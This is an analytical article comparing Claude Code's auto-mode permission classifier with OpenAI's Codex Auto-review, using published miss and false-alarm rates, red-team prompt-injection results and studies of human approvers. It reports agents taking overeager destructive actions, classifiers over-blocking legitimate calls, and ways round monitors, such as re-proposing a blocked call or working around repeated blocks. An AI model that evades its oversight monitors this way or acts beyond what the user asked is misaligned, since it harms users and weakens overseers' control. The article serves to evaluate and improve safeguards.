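Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because an agent that has misjudged its permissions could lead the classifier to make the same mistake. It also removes tool results, since hostile instructions usually enter a session through them. When Anthropic restored the prose and tool results, the classifier did worse on the real overeager actions. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

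The drawback is that the classifier lacks some facts. For example, if the user asks the agent to delete the merged branches, the classifier receives the request and the delete command, but not the server's list of which branches are merged. It also can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

Later versions fill some of these gaps without showing the classifier raw tool results. According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself now checks for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and passes what it finds to the classifier. The classifier also blocks certain forced deletions if the path is in a variable whose value appeared only in earlier output. The agent can clear that block by writing out the full path.

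Because the classifier has so little other input, it gives the user's messages great weight. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed the agent to propose particular calls so that they could record auto mode's verdicts. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. They had to move it to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, for the test to work.

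### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic published these figures in March 2026:

| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic doesn't explain why 6.6% of the 52 actions isn't a whole number.

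The classifier missed real overeager actions three times as often as synthetic leaks. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for the synthetic set is 4.4% to 7.3% and the one for the 52 real actions starts at about 9%. But the two sets contain different kinds of harm. Sending secrets to an unknown address goes against almost any request, so the classifier rarely has to decide whether the user agreed to it. Most of the misses on real actions that Anthropic examined came from that decision. The gap therefore shows that this synthetic set was a poor guide to how well the classifier catches overeager actions, but not that synthetic cases are easier in general.

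The 17% may be a little optimistic. Anthropic used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, so they weren't a fresh test.

### Vague requests and hidden effects

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch, using 128 requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped.

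Part of the problem was the exemption for edits to project files, which meant the classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a state file. But among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. These rates come from requests written to be ambiguous, so they don't contradict Anthropic's figures, but they suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely users say what they want.

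A command's text also doesn't always show what it does. "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but the project's own build file determines what is deleted, and that could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. The paper compares auto mode's classifier with its own system, Caper, which runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a language model a report of the effects, and undoes them if the model rejects them.

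| Approval inside Claude Code | Hidden-tool tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked | Harm on SABER, a broader benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| Caper | 6.9% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Both rows use the same OpenAI model, instead of Anthropic's, to make the decision. The rates therefore aren't those of the product people use, but the comparison is good evidence that observing effects helps. The method can't help with the shared branches, because Caper cuts off the network during the trial run. It does this because restoring the local workspace wouldn't bring back branches that the server had deleted.

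Sharma and colleagues also tested the opposite risk, that a system blocks too much. They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo and gave five defences thousands of calls that the tasks didn't need. Each call had a weight from 1 (a harmless read) to 27 (an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money). By weight, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls. The other four defences, with the same model making the decisions, allowed 8% to 11%.

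Auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the calls that a task was entitled to make, while the other four defences refused 5% to 32%. Task completion fell by 3.4 percentage points with auto mode and by 11 to 35 points with three of the others. The fourth, Progent, writes a list of permitted calls for each task and updates it as results arrive. It allowed 10% of the calls it should have refused and did not reduce task completion. A defence can therefore be stricter than auto mode and still let the agent work.

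In the same experiment, auto mode gave the same verdict on about 95% to 96% of calls when the researchers repeated the test with identical input. An agent might sometimes get a blocked call approved by proposing it again.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

An imperfect classifier can still do better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

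The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them blocked the command, and the rest of this table follows from that:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

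If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, and had been just as attentive, they would have caught six more dangerous commands and raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Both judged the same commands, so neither had easier cases, and the difference is far too large to be chance. It is strong evidence that people who click through a stream of prompts are poor reviewers.

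The setting was artificial, however. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though they also knew they were being evaluated. A dangerous command that appears abruptly probably has little to do with the user's request, so a classifier that compares the two should easily catch it. The branch deletion is harder to catch because it looks like a way of doing what the user asked. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked.

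The comparison matters less for people who had already stopped reviewing agent actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, even a classifier with a high miss rate adds protection.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

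Unlike the tester study, these were real tasks with real consequences. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag the two modes at different rates. If it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Without the flagging rates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which mode had less harm overall.

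Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session can change production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of its session transcripts. This figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms, and at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone could account for it. Vorwerck nevertheless presents it as a sign that the classifier is useful.

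### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test for prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This result is weak evidence about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks off. At that rate, even if auto mode did nothing, a model would get through 720 attempts with no successful attack about half the time, and three such models would all do so about one time in seven. Measuring what auto mode adds would require attacks that often succeed against the unprotected agent.

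If all ten runs of a scenario had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 72 cases, and the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 5%. Willison (2026) welcomed the finding but wanted more independent confirmation.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provided more useful evidence about the classifier itself by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions that the exercise raised for developers: when to intervene, what counts as the user's permission, where information may safely go, and how much the monitor should read. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public.

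Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks that Apollo had shared and a second set that it had withheld. The second set is the better test, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier on it. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. But Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the new version, so some of the gain may come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

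In late August, Willison (2026) reported that a security researcher had found an attack on auto mode that the researcher said worked about 80% of the time.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and, by default, blocks network access. The agent can do anything the sandbox permits without review. For anything else, it asks for approval, and a second Codex agent decides. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as OpenAI's alternative to both constant approval prompts and unrestricted access.

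Under Codex's default settings, a command to delete branches on a shared server would go to the reviewer because it requires the network, but a command to delete files in the project folder generally would not. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the workspace and would never have reached its reviewer.

The reviewer also reads more than Claude Code's classifier does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts with read-only commands. It could therefore check whether the branches are merged. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and arguments from the agent it is judging.

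| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools and most project edits | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Model that decides | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, low reasoning effort (April 2026) |
| Blocked in ordinary use | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls | 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| Missed, synthetic cases | 5.7% of data leaks | 9.7% of overeager actions |
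| Missed, real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | No figure |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, leaving 720 that someone approving by hand would have been prompted to review. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent stopped and asked the user after only three of the denials.

The rates of blocked actions in the table aren't directly comparable, because the sandbox removes most harmless actions before Codex's reviewer decides. The reviewer blocked 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. The table's 0.9% comes from the 99.1% approval rate that OpenAI measured on requests users had approved. People approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

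The recall figures for Auto-review come from synthetic cases, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included the other categories, such as destructive deletions, recall on prompt injections fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because those cases weren't serious enough. Without a set of real overeager actions like Anthropic's 52, it is impossible to say which system misses fewer of them.

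Trajectory Labs also tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. The unprotected agent was vulnerable enough here for the test to show that protection helps, though part of the improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access also removes. The comparison with Claude Code is less reliable because Anthropic paid for the test, Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

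Neither company reported the time per check in its original account. The closest measurement is from Wu and colleagues, whose language model took a median of 3.3 seconds to approve a command based on its text and the conversation, and at least 11.4 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases. An agent can usually wait that long before an occasional risky command, but that would be far too slow for a check on every token.

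### After a block

When either system denies an action, it tells the agent to find a safer way instead of working around the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons for blocking an action. Claude Code did the same at first, but in most sessions the agent now gets only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", according to Anthropic. In the ToolSafe experiments, attacks on one agent succeeded much more often when it received only a safety rating than when it received the full analysis. Claude Code's change may therefore make it harder for the agent to recover, although a fixed message also gives a misdirected agent less help in rewording its request.

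Both systems stop relying on the reviewer after repeated denials. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer still checks that retry and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

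After repeated blocks, Claude Code falls back to prompting the user, which depends on the same human attention that failed in the tester study. These prompts are rarer, so users may read them more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

Some sessions, such as automated overnight jobs, have no person to ask. In March, Anthropic ended such sessions when they reached the limit. Anthropic's later documentation describes a softer response, in which Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Repeated false alarms therefore no longer end the job, but an agent can also keep trying to get around a block.
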